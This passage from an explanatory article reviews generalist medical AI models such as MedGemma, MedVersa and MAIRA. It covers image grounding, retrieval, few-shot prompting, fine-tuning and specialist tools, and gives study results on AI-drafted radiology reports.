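Adding modalities can also weaken abilities a model already had. Between versions 1 and 1.5, the small MedGemma model's score on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8. Google points out that SLAKE scores answers by word overlap, a crude measure, and that developers can recover performance on a narrow task by fine-tuning.

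### Outlines, boxes and measurements

A language model can mark a region in an image by writing its coordinates as text. MedGemma 1.5 draws a box by writing four numbers between 0 and 1 that give the positions of two opposite corners. Google scored the boxes by *intersection over union*, the area the model's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. MedGemma 1.5 averaged 38%, up from 3.1% for its predecessor and close to Gemini 3 Pro's 39.1%. A box of exactly the right size would score about 38% if it were shifted sideways by 45% of its width. That is precise enough to point to the left lung but not to measure anything. The boxes in this test marked normal anatomy, not disease.

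To outline structures precisely, some developers add a second network. Razzaq and colleagues describe MedPLIB, whose language model can output a special token that a *mask decoder* turns into a pixel-by-pixel outline. *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MedVersa, a similar system whose language model either answers in text or passes the task to vision modules that locate or outline structures.

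When a model writes a measurement or count as text, the output doesn't directly give the probability of a particular value or range. Suppose a model estimates the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and writes "55" one digit at a time. If it gives the first 5 a probability of 0.9, that probability covers every value from 50 to 59, so it isn't the probability that the answer is 55 or between 53 and 57.

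In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical model to give a probability to each value on a list of permitted answers, instead of writing its answer as text. They compared it with a version of the same model that wrote text. On heart and eye measurements, the average error was 2.95 with the list and 3.34 with text. On counting blood cells, text did better, with an average error of 2.14 cells against 2.52 with the list.

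The larger gain was in calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of miscalibration fell 9- to 126-fold in three of the four task groups, though each group had only 126 or 200 test cases. Tang and Chen acknowledge that their model had more training signals per image than the text version, so the output format may not explain all of the difference. They dropped boxes from the study because their way of representing coordinates failed to locate findings.

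### Where the medical knowledge comes from

Developers can train a model on medical text so that it stores the knowledge in its parameters, or give it relevant documents when it answers a question.

General models learn a lot of medicine from the internet, which reduces the advantage of training on medical text. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general-purpose model, scored 7.7 points higher on the MedQA exam questions than MedGemma 1.5, a medical model of similar size. Size also has a large effect, as the original MedGemma scored 64.4% with 4 billion parameters and 85.3% with 27 billion.

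Knowledge stored in a model's parameters also goes out of date, and a doctor can't check where a statement came from. *Retrieval* deals with both problems. The software encodes the question as a vector, compares it with stored vectors for a collection of documents and puts the closest matches into the prompt. When a guideline changes, developers can update the system by replacing a file.

The collection can also consist of past patients' cases. *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026) describes such a system for CT scans of the bowel. The system compares a new scan with every scan in the training set and gives MedGemma the radiologists' conclusions from the five most similar cases, with an instruction not to copy them. The instruction is needed because a model can easily repeat the diagnosis of another patient whose scan merely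 looks similar. A model may also misapply a real guideline that it cites.

The leading systems have not adopted the knowledge graphs that Moor and colleagues hoped for. Where formal knowledge is still used, it mostly helps with training or works outside the model. MedCLIP, an image-and-text model that Razzaq and colleagues describe, uses the Unified Medical Language System, an American database that links different terms for the same medical concept. If two patients' reports both describe a normal chest, MedCLIP treats each report as a partial match for the other patient's X-ray during training. This fixes the flaw in contrastive learning mentioned earlier. Evaluators use RadGraph, which turns radiology reports into small graphs of findings and relations, to compare a model's report with a radiologist's.

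The newest models use formal knowledge by calling other software. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that MedGemma 2 can write database queries to fetch a patient's history, write code that computes clinical scores and cite passages from PubMed or a hospital's own guidelines. A clinical score follows a fixed rule, so a short program will compute it the same way every time, while a language model calculating it in text might not. People can read the query and the code, which gives them some of the transparency that knowledge graphs were meant to provide, but the reasoning that connects them still happens in the model's parameters.

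### From Med-PaLM M to MedGemma 2

Google's Med-PaLM M (2023) was the first prominent attempt to build the generalist medical AI that Moor and colleagues had proposed. It accepted clinical text, medical images and genomic data, processed them with a single set of parameters and answered in text. Its largest version had about 562 billion parameters, and Google tested it on 14 tasks, from answering medical questions to interpreting mammograms.

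MedVersa was built by a group including Topol and Rajpurkar, who were the senior authors on the 2023 proposal. It accepts images and text and can produce text as well as boxes and outlines on images, so it comes closer than Med-PaLM M to the flexible output they described. Its developers reported the best results to date on nine tasks. But they trained it on more than 13 million annotated examples covering 11 tasks, so it is weak evidence that a generalist model can work well with few labels.

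Mohta and Golden (2026) announced MedGemma 2, the current version, on December 3, 2026, in *Introducing MedGemma 2*. According to Toolome's directory entry *MedGemma 2*, the model accepts text, images, three-dimensional volumes and video, and its smaller version also accepts audio, but it produces only text. MedGemma 2 uses the image encoder of its general-purpose base model, Gemma 4, while earlier versions had a separate medical encoder.

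The larger version is a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks to reduce computation. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token. On MedAgentBench, which tests whether a model can use tools for medical tasks, it scored 86.3%, compared with 81.3% for the Gemma 4 model of the same size. The smaller version scored 82.3% on MedQA, 13 points higher than MedGemma 1.5, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). The newer base model may have contributed as much to this improvement as the medical training did. A compressed build of the smaller version runs offline on a phone, but Faisal reports that Google has published no accuracy scores for that build.

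General-purpose frontier models are still far ahead on medical knowledge, but not on CT or MRI scans. The table shows Google's test results from April 2026, which predate MedGemma 2.

| Test (accuracy, %) | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
| Harder exam questions (MedXpertQA, text only) | 16.4 | 17.5 | 78.2 |
| Skin conditions | 73.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
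| Diabetic eye disease | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| Conditions on CT volumes | 61.1 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Conditions on MRI volumes | 64.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |

Google adjusted the prompts to suit MedGemma 1.5 and found that rewording a prompt sometimes changed the scores significantly, so small differences in the table mean little. Newer frontier models may also have narrowed the gap on scans.

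## Giving the model a new task

Moor and colleagues predicted that adapting a generalist model would be "as easy as describing the task in plain English". Besides writing an instruction, a user can put a few labelled examples in the prompt, train a small classifier on the numbers the model computes internally, or fine-tune the model. Only fine-tuning changes the model's existing parameters, though a classifier adds new ones on top.

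In *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tried all four on naming the type of wound in a photograph. They used two public collections. The Kaggle collection has ten categories, such as burns, bruises and pressure wounds, and Medetec has nine, including the skin lesions of meningitis.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The prompting column is for Qwen 3.5 27B, a general-purpose model run on a laptop. The other columns show the best of several ordinary image networks first trained on labelled everyday photographs.

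| Labelled photographs | Prompting | Small classifier on a frozen network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, none | 58.0 (instruction alone) | – | – |
| Kaggle, 10 | 63.6 (random examples) | – | – |
| Kaggle, 305 | 78.1 (chosen examples) | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Kaggle, 1,219 | 87.2 (chosen examples) | 71.6 | 80.8 |
| Medetec, none | 36.7 (instruction alone) | – | – |
| Medetec, 10 | 38.9 (random examples) | – | – |
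| Medetec, 118 | 52.7 (chosen examples) | 41.3 | 38.9 |
| Medetec, 470 | 67.8 (chosen examples) | 64.4 | 56.7 |

Every prompt with examples contained ten. In the rows for 10 photographs, the software drew the examples at random, and in the rows below, it picked the ten most useful from all the labelled photographs. The test sets had only 250 and 90 photographs, so gaps of a few points mean little. The trained networks were modest, and an encoder pretrained on medical images might have done better.

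### An instruction alone

This method needs no labelled cases and is free to set up. The prompt in the wound study listed the permitted categories and asked for exactly one. Qwen 3.5 27B scored 58.0% on Kaggle, where guessing would have scored about 10%, so it could already classify some wounds. The smallest of the eleven models tested scored 12.8%.

An instruction names the categories but doesn't show the boundaries between them, so a model can strongly favour one answer. *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, could detect breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The model flagged every tumour image, but also 80% of the normal ones.

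### A few examples in the prompt

The user can put labelled images in the prompt ahead of the new one, and the model processes them all as a single sequence. It keeps nothing afterwards, so it has to process the examples again for every request. On a laptop, Qwen 3.5 27B took about 8 seconds per photograph with two examples, 25 seconds with ten and 44 seconds with twenty. Accuracy mostly stopped improving after eight to ten examples.

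The choice of examples mattered far more than their number. Ten random photographs added 5.6 points on Kaggle and 2.2 on Medetec. To choose better ones, the software computed an embedding of each photograph with CLIP and found the 30 labelled photographs closest to the new one. It then picked ten of them, one at a time, by this score:

score = 0.7 × (similarity to the new photograph) − 0.3 × (similarity to the closest example already picked)

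Suppose candidate A has a similarity of 0.90 to the new photograph and 0.95 to an example already in the prompt, while candidate B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.60. A scores 0.345 and B scores 0.415, so the software picks B, which adds more variety. With examples chosen this way, Qwen 3.5 27B reached 87.2% on Kaggle. Each prompt held only ten examples, but the team needed hundreds of labelled photographs to choose from.

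A model could do well at this by copying the labels of similar pictures. To check, Martvel and colleagues took a vote among the labels of the ten closest photographs, weighted by similarity, without using a language model. The vote scored 70.8% on Kaggle. Given the same ten photographs, Qwen 3.5 27B kept 96% of the answers the vote got right and corrected 62% of those it got wrong, so it was doing more than copying. The smallest Qwen model scored 32.8%, so anyone limited to a model of that size would do better with the vote.

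Even the large model chose a label from its examples 98% of the time. It will therefore almost certainly miss a diagnosis that none of the ten examples shows, which is a weakness for rare conditions.

In a pathology study by Ferber and colleagues, GPT-4V's accuracy at telling colon tumour from normal tissue rose from 61.7% to 90% when it was given ten random examples of each category. On two other tasks, it beat small image networks trained on the same example images by 3.3 and 6.6 points. Pathology encoders with access to the full training sets still beat GPT-4V, by about 10 points on colon polyps and 18 to 19 points on a task with eight tissue types.

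A more sceptical study, *SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on 111 problems written by eleven medical experts. Michael Moor, the lead author of the 2023 proposal, is a senior author. Each problem came with at least two worked examples designed to teach the task. The examples raised accuracy on open-ended questions by an average of 8 points. GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 49.9%, but the medical model LLaVA-Med fell from 21.7% to 10.2%. Seven models did worse than a program that picked a random answer from the examples.

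Rieff and colleagues also found that a single irrelevant example could cut performance by up to 9.5%, and that putting the most relevant example last could raise it by up to 71%. A hospital would therefore have to control the order of its examples as well as their content. The scores may be too high, because a language model graded the answers. Clinicians judged 43.2% of GPT-4o's answers correct when it had examples, and the team suspects that the automatic grader accepted answers that merely imitated the examples' wording.

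Newer models still differ in whether examples help them. According to *MedGPT-oss* (2026), one example raised that model's score on the Patient-trial benchmark from 48.8% to 55.6% but lowered Hulu-Med's from 51.0% to 47.0%. Choosing better examples also helps. In *MedICL*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose examples that matched the scan type and body part, and checked them before use. Without any training, their method reached 71% of a fine-tuned model's performance on open-ended radiology questions.

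### A small classifier on a frozen network

A developer can train a single layer to map an encoder's embedding of an image to a diagnosis. For an embedding of 768 numbers and ten categories, the layer has 7,690 parameters (768 weights and one offset per category), so training takes little compute. The encoder does not change, as in the Michigan team's tests of NeuroVFM, so many classifiers can share one copy. Each classifier is a specialist model that can do only the task it was trained for.

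A classifier's accuracy depends on whether its encoder captures the relevant features, and a good result for one organ doesn't guarantee a good result for another. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) compares classifiers built on several encoders. BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and text, was the best on breast scans, with an AUC of 0.952, and the worst on liver scans, with an AUC of 0.729.

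The amount of labelled data can also change which encoder is best. An encoder that the developers had fully retrained on ultrasound gave the best liver result, 0.869, but with 1% of the labels it scored 0.560, close to chance. BiomedCLIP still scored 0.791 on breast scans with 1% of the labels and 0.892 with 10%.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach an encoder to pick up features it previously ignored. It needs the most labelled data and computing power, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the categories change. A common shortcut is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to each large parameter table. A 768 by 768 table has 589,824 numbers. The correction is the product of two narrow tables, 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, which together have 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many.

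Fine-tuning on too few cases can give worse results than leaving the network frozen. On Medetec, the best fine-tuned network did worse than the best frozen one at both sizes in the table. The result also depends on the starting model. When Sellergren and colleagues fine-tuned the small Gemma 3 model to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, it ended up giving the more common answer every time. MedGemma, which had already learned from radiology images, did not.

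The part of the model that the developer trains also matters. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma 1.5 in three ways on three public datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Breast cancer, ultrasound | COVID-19, CT | Pneumonia, child chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model fine-tuned with LoRA to write the answer | 89.3 | 83.7 | 70.0 |
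| Small classifier on the frozen image encoder | 86.0 | 81.3 | 69.9 |
| Image encoder alone, fine-tuned to choose a category | 93.3 | 89.1 | 85.2 |

The encoder performed best when the team trained it directly on the categories, with no language model attached. But this training turns the generalist model into a specialist that can no longer take instructions or explain its answer.

### Adapting to a new scanner

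A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Moor and colleagues claimed that examples in the prompt could deal with such shifts, provided the model had already been trained on extremely diverse data. They wrote that a hospital could teach a generalist model to interpret X-rays from a brand-new scanner by showing it a small set of examples, whereas a conventional model would need retraining on a whole new dataset.

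None of the studies of prompt examples above changed the scanner while keeping the task the same, so they test this claim only indirectly. The pathology results are encouraging, because ten random images per category were enough for a large gain. In the wound results, though, a handful of random examples did little, and the large gains came from choosing among hundreds of labelled photographs, which a hospital won't have for a scanner it has just installed.

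Examples are also limited because they don't change the image encoder. If the new scanner makes every lung look brighter, examples from that scanner could show the model that this brightness is normal. But if the scanner smooths away the fine texture that the encoder relies on to detect early scarring, more examples will not restore that texture.

The effect of a scanner is hard to measure. RETFound's accuracy at predicting stroke fell sharply in UK Biobank, but the patients differed as well as the cameras. A second problem is that a model can have trained on images from one of the sources being compared. Sellergren and colleagues tested the small MedGemma model on chest X-rays using the F1 score, which is high only when a model catches most cases and raises few false alarms. Given only an instruction, MedGemma scored 88.9 for five conditions on images from MIMIC-CXR, one of its training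 sources, and 48.1 for the same conditions on Stanford images, which it had never trained on.

Label quality and the choice of cases may explain more of this gap than the change of hospital, even though the gap looks like a severe distribution shift. MedGemma scored only 40.5 on another selection of MIMIC-CXR images, and radiologists had reviewed the labels in the set where it scored 88.9. A direct test of the 2023 claim would scan the same patients on the old and new machines, keep the labels the same, and measure accuracy with and without examples from the new machine.

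### Generalists against specialists

Specialist models did better in the most systematic recent comparison. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 open medical vision-language models, including three versions of MedGemma, and compared them with 23 conventional image networks. The three datasets, listed in the table above, contain 780 ultrasound images, 746 CT images and 5,856 X-rays. The medical models averaged 86.2%, 81.4% and 75.8%, and struggled to match even the average conventional network.

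The team trained small classifiers on the output of every layer to find where each model lost accuracy. Much of the loss came from encoders that captured too little of the relevant detail. The language models also made poor use of what they received. In these models the image comes before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the question cannot change how the model processes the image. Accuracy sometimes fell further when the model turned its result into words.

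Medical training brought little benefit in this test. Three medical models built on a Qwen model beat it by only 0.6 to 1.4 points after the same fine-tuning. MedGemma 1.5 beat its Gemma 3 base by 1.2 points, but the original MedGemma was 1.7 points worse. Google had found a much larger advantage for MedGemma with no fine-tuning or only 10% of the labels. Both results make sense if medical pretraining mainly makes up for missing labels, since the advantage would then shrink as labels become plentiful.

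The comparison also favoured the specialists, because each task had only two or three possible answers and hundreds or thousands of labelled images. With very few labels, generalists do better. *Assessing Large Multimodal Models for One-Shot Learning and Interpretability* compares four general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 14 image-only methods on eight biomedical tasks. With one training image per category, the general models performed better.

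The ability to take on a new task with few labelled examples is the strongest argument for using generalist models in rare diseases, where there are too few cases to train a specialist model. But generalist models are prone to report the usual finding when the actual one is rare. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tests models on unusual anatomy. In one experiment, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick answered 170 questions, half about typical images and half about atypical ones. Adding one typical and one atypical example to the prompt did not close the gap in accuracy between the two halves.

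Specialist models have a clearer advantage in finding and outlining small lesions. Most generalist models learn by matching a whole scan with a whole report, and a one-centimetre tumour fills a tiny part of an abdominal CT. Specialist segmentation models learn from outlines drawn by experts, which show exactly where each lesion is. Generalist models are still weak at locating even normal anatomy. When the large MedGemma model drew boxes around structures on chest X-rays, the boxes had an average intersection over union of 16% with the correct ones, even though the model's training included such boxes.

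### A generalist that calls specialists

Wang, Hu and colleagues built HetMedAgent, a system in which a general language model consults specialist models (*Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, 2026). It predicts whether a patient will be hospitalised for cardiovascular disease within 180 days, whether the cause will be heart failure, and how severe the episode will be. They tested it on 613 cases from 514 heart patients.

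GPT-4o receives the patient's history and calls the specialists that fit the available data. One specialist turns the written findings of an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) into a diagnosis, and another does the same with an image of an electrocardiogram (ECG). Each also returns a confidence score, based on the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. The software puts the diagnoses into GPT-4o's prompt, each with a weight proportional to:

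confidence × (1 − disagreement with the other specialists)

With two specialists, the disagreement term has no effect, because each disagrees with the other by the same amount and the term cancels when the software scales the weights to add up to 1. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 0.6 and 0.4 whether the diagnoses match or conflict. Wang and colleagues list tests with more than two specialists as future work.

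Disagreement between specialists still affects which cases go to a doctor. The software averages three signs of uncertainty: low confidence, disagreement and a lack of coherence in GPT-4o's reasoning. It refers a case if the average exceeds 0.5, which happened in 114 of the 613 cases. The predictions were more accurate for the cases it kept, so the rule did pick out harder ones. But the confidence score measures how sure a specialist was of its wording, not whether the diagnosis was right, and the rule ignores how dangerous a mistake would be.

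GPT-4o alone had an average AUC of 0.671 across the three tasks. Adding only the ECG specialist raised it to 0.734, adding only the echocardiogram specialist raised it to 0.752, and adding both raised it to 0.798. The system with both specialists beat Meditron, the best of the medical language models tested, by only 6.6 points. Nearly all the evidence comes from one institution. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might gain less from the specialists.

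### A generalist with specialist knowledge built in

*Super-Generalist* takes a different approach and trains one CT model on both kinds of data, scans paired with reports and scans on which experts have outlined tumours. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to outline organs, specific types of tumour, and lesions of any type. A scan in which experts marked only liver tumours may also contain an unmarked kidney tumour, so the loss for lesions of any type counts only the regions where the labels are reliable.
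2. The model learns to match scans with reports one organ at a time. It compares the liver region of a scan with the sentences about the liver, which keeps a small finding from getting lost in the whole scan.
3. When the model processes a description of a lesion, the training penalises it for giving weight to parts of the scan outside the lesion's predicted outline.

The model diagnoses a disease by comparing the scan with a positive and a negative phrase, much as CheXzero does. On a test covering 54 diseases in the abdomen and lower chest, its AUC averaged 90.1 out of 100. The best generalist trained without outlines scored 84.9. Three rival methods that the team adapted to use both kinds of data scored between 85.8 and 86.7.

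Outlines don't help everywhere. OpenVocabCT, one of the adapted models, scored 94.2 on the spleen, against 82.9 for the best pure generalist, but 68.1 on the lungs, against the generalist's 92.7. Outlines also require much of the expert labelling that generalist models were meant to avoid.

The Super-Generalist team also trained a separate version of its model on scans and reports from Merlin, a collection from a different population, and reports an AUC of 85.1 on it. The team presents this as evidence that the model generalises across populations, but the result shows only that the training method works in both. It does not show that a hospital could use a model trained on one population unchanged on the other.

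## Drafting radiology reports

Moor and colleagues list radiology reports first among the uses of generalist medical AI. At least one American health system has tested AI drafts in routine care since late 2023. In a report, the radiologist describes what the images show in the *findings* section and sums up what matters in the *impression*. A drafting model writes some or all of this text, and a radiologist corrects and signs it.

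### From X-ray to signed report

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, June 2025) describes how generative AI helps draft radiograph reports at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system based in Chicago. One of its examples is an X-ray of a right knee.

When the new images are ready, the hospital's record system sends them to a server with a few lines of text that list the radiologist's name, the type of examination, the reason for it ("Pain"), and the name and rough date of an earlier X-ray, in this case one from the past five weeks. The software picks the most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part (Huang, 2025, supplement).

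The server crops the black borders and arranges all the images in one square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with the new ones on the right and the old ones on the left. The new images therefore share a strip only 512 pixels wide. An image encoder processes the square, and a language model writes the report one token at a time. A draft takes a median of 3 seconds.

The knee draft describes a joint replacement with both parts in the expected position, no fracture, and gas and soft-tissue changes left by surgery. It also mentions a large piece of bone at the back of the joint that was visible on the earlier X-ray. The model received both sets of images, so it can make that comparison without inventing it.

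The draft then appears as a template in PowerScribe, the dictation program the radiologists already use. Radiologists who choose to use it check it against the images, edit it and sign it, much as a senior radiologist corrects a trainee's draft. Other doctors rely on the signed version.

A database logs every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. Huang and colleagues used this log to measure how heavily radiologists edited the drafts, dividing the number of words replaced, added or deleted by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other body parts, so a 50-word draft would need about 16 word changes for a chest and 32 for a knee or a wrist. This measure gives a one-word change of style the same weight as the deletion of a dangerously wrong "no".

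### Linking each sentence to the image

Moor and colleagues wanted drafts to have *grounding*, which ties each statement to the part of the image that supports it. One way is to train the model to write the coordinates of a box after each finding, as MedGemma 1.5 does when it marks a lung. The reporting software can hide the coordinates and highlight the box when the radiologist clicks on the sentence. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model for chest X-rays, can write reports in this form, but the Northwestern model produces only text.

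Grounded reports are harder to train on than ordinary ones, because someone has to draw a box around each finding on the image, and routine reports don't include these boxes.

A simpler approach identifies the findings first and then adds the text. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Liew, 2026) describes such a system at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. A specialist model checks a chest X-ray for ten findings. Each one it detects appears as a tag with a probability and a heat map of its location. The radiologist accepts or rejects each tag, and the software puts the accepted findings into a template.

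Grounding, which links each finding to a box on the image, makes false statements easier to catch. If the box for a "lung nodule" surrounds the end of a rib, the radiologist can quickly reject the finding. Grounding does little to reveal findings the model missed, because they have no box. It also does little to help check a statement such as "no fracture", which covers every bone in the image.

### Scoring a draft

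Developers usually score a draft by comparing it with the report a radiologist wrote for the same images. The cheapest method is to count shared words. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the draft + words in the radiologist's report)

Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no pneumothorax on the right side" and the draft has "There is a pneumothorax on the right side". (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse.) Seven of the eight words match, so the draft scores 14/16, or 0.88, although it reverses the finding. If the draft had been "The right lung is fully expanded", which means much the same, only "the right" would match in the same order, and the score would be 4/14, or 0.29.

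Whole reports score far lower than the reversed sentence. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, tested four models on chest X-ray impressions rewritten in a standard format, and the average ROUGE-L ranged from 0.22 to 0.28. BLEU, another popular score, counts matching runs of words and has the same weakness. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, warn that even random or template sentences can score well on both.

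*RadGraph F1* compares the draft's graph of findings, body parts and relations with the reference report's graph. RadGraph marks each finding as present, absent or uncertain, so "pneumothorax, absent" would not match "pneumothorax, present". But the draft would still get credit for the location, and missing a pneumothorax lowers the score no more than missing a healed rib fracture.

RadGraph scores also depend on how a hospital words its reports. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* that their model, Janus-Pro-CXR, scored 25.8 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR and 58.6 on X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals. The model was trained on reports from both sources, so much of the gap is probably because the Chinese hospitals word their reports more uniformly.

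Newer scores use a language model to compare reports. RadFact, for instance, checks whether each sentence in one report follows from the other. This method recognises paraphrases and detects reversed findings, as long as the model's judgements are reliable.

The most informative but slowest method is for radiologists to compare the draft with the images, count the errors and decide which ones could affect the patient's care. Many studies use RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology created for radiologists to review each other's work. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss and 3 an unacceptable miss, and the letter "b" marks a miss that matters clinically.

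### The Northwestern results

Northwestern offered drafts to a limited group of radiologists between November 15, 2023 and April 24, 2024. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that these radiologists had reported with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using the model. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other X-rays, and about four in five were chest X-rays. The team left out any examination that a trainee had helped to report.

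Reports took an average of 159.8 seconds with a draft and 189.2 seconds without one, a saving of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be as small as 8 seconds or as large as 51. The saving remained when the team left out each radiologist in turn, so it did not depend on any one of them. Radiologists who did not use the drafts got no faster over the same period, which makes a department-wide change an unlikely explanation.

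Other radiologists then rated 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing which. They scored clinical accuracy from 1 (the rater disagrees with most of the report) to 4 (all findings appropriately reported). Neither accuracy (p = 0.41) nor text quality (p = 0.06) differed significantly between the two groups. But the raters agreed unanimously on accuracy for only 61% of the reports, so a small drop in quality could have gone unnoticed. Radiologists added a correction to 17 signed reports written with drafts and 16 written without.

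The comparison has other weaknesses. The study didn't assign X-rays at random, and radiologists could choose whether to use the draft, so they may have used it more on easy X-rays. Matching by body region doesn't rule that out. The study covered one health system, which had built the model itself, and eight of the 14 authors reported patents at some stage of the application process.

The model's image encoder has 86 million parameters and its language model 125 million, together about a twentieth of the small MedGemma's total. It has one task and handles X-rays of any body part but not CT or MRI scans, so it is a specialist model in the sense used here. Tests of models of different sizes suggested that a larger version would write better drafts, which might save more time.

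The team also used the drafts to find emergencies. Software searched each draft for a pneumothorax that needed urgent treatment and that the patient's doctors would not already expect, excluding, for example, patients who had just had chest surgery. Text is useful for this because it can describe how large the pneumothorax is and whether the patient already has a chest tube. A program that only detects whether a pneumothorax is present would also raise an alert for every patient already being treated for one.

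The software screened 97,651 X-rays between February 5 and April 24, 2024, without sending alerts. According to the radiologists' final reports, 33 of these X-rays showed a pneumothorax that met the criteria and led to a call to the patient's clinical team. The software had flagged 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 72.7%, and its specificity was 99.9%.

With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. The radiologists had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain in eight of the nine cases the software missed. The specificity is less impressive than it looks, because only about one X-ray in 3,000 showed an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax. The software flagged 78 X-rays, about one a day, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax of some kind and 24 met all the criteria.

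The system could alert doctors sooner. Its flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, the emergency department sent a patient home because a preliminary reading had missed a large pneumothorax, and called the patient back six hours later. The system ran silently, so the study can't show whether alerts would have changed what doctors did.

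### Drafts that nobody edited

The Northwestern study measured signed reports, after radiologists had corrected the drafts. Other studies have tested what the models write on their own.

Sharma and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, trained MAIRA-X, a model that drafts reports, on 2.4 million chest X-ray studies from Mayo. It uses earlier examinations and describes catheters and tubes in detail, because the position of a tube's tip matters and a patient in intensive care may have several tubes. Nine radiologists reviewed the original and generated reports for 600 studies without knowing which was which. Three rated each report, and 561 studies had complete ratings. Half of the 600 studies came from a set in which every patient had at least one line or tube, so that half was harder than average.

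| | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors per report | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Reports with something left out | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with a wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reports acceptable without changes | 84.6% | 79.3% |

Sharma and colleagues write that MAIRA-X made "slightly more" critical errors and that 97.4% of its sentences were acceptable, against 97.7% in the original reports. "Slightly" is generous, because about one and a half times as many of its reports had a critical error. The difference barely shows in the sentence figures because most sentences in a report are routine. Much of the gap came from omissions, which grounding would not expose. MAIRA-X was also relatively weak at recognising misplaced tubes, which made up only 7.7% of the lines and tubes in Mayo's data, although it did much better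 than MAIRA-2.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, compared five models on 478 patients from a Seoul emergency department who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists rated the generated reports and the original one for each patient, without knowing the source. The table shows how often they found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss (3b on the RADPEER scale), how often they considered a report usable with at most minor changes, and how often a report contained information that a single frontal X-ray can't provide.

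| Source of report | Unacceptable miss | Usable | Invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead, a commercial model, beat the radiologists by a wide margin. At least one author is affiliated with its developer, Soombit.ai. The original reports were also fairly easy to beat, since their median length was five words and residents had written most of those dated before March 2024. The ratings may not carry over to departments where radiologists write full reports.

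MedGemma came close to the radiologists and beat MAIRA-2, although MAIRA-2 specialises in chest X-rays. Its reports were the longest, with a median of 275 words, and the raters found them the least clear. A radiologist might take longer to check a report of that length than to dictate a new one.

Unedited drafts from the best chest X-ray models are roughly comparable with routine human reports, sometimes better and sometimes worse. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, with false negatives in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. These figures cover only chest X-rays and don't show what a radiologist would sign after starting from such a draft.

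### How much time drafts save

Among these studies, only Bai and colleagues ran a randomised trial. They assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR, a one-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist corrected the reports before release.

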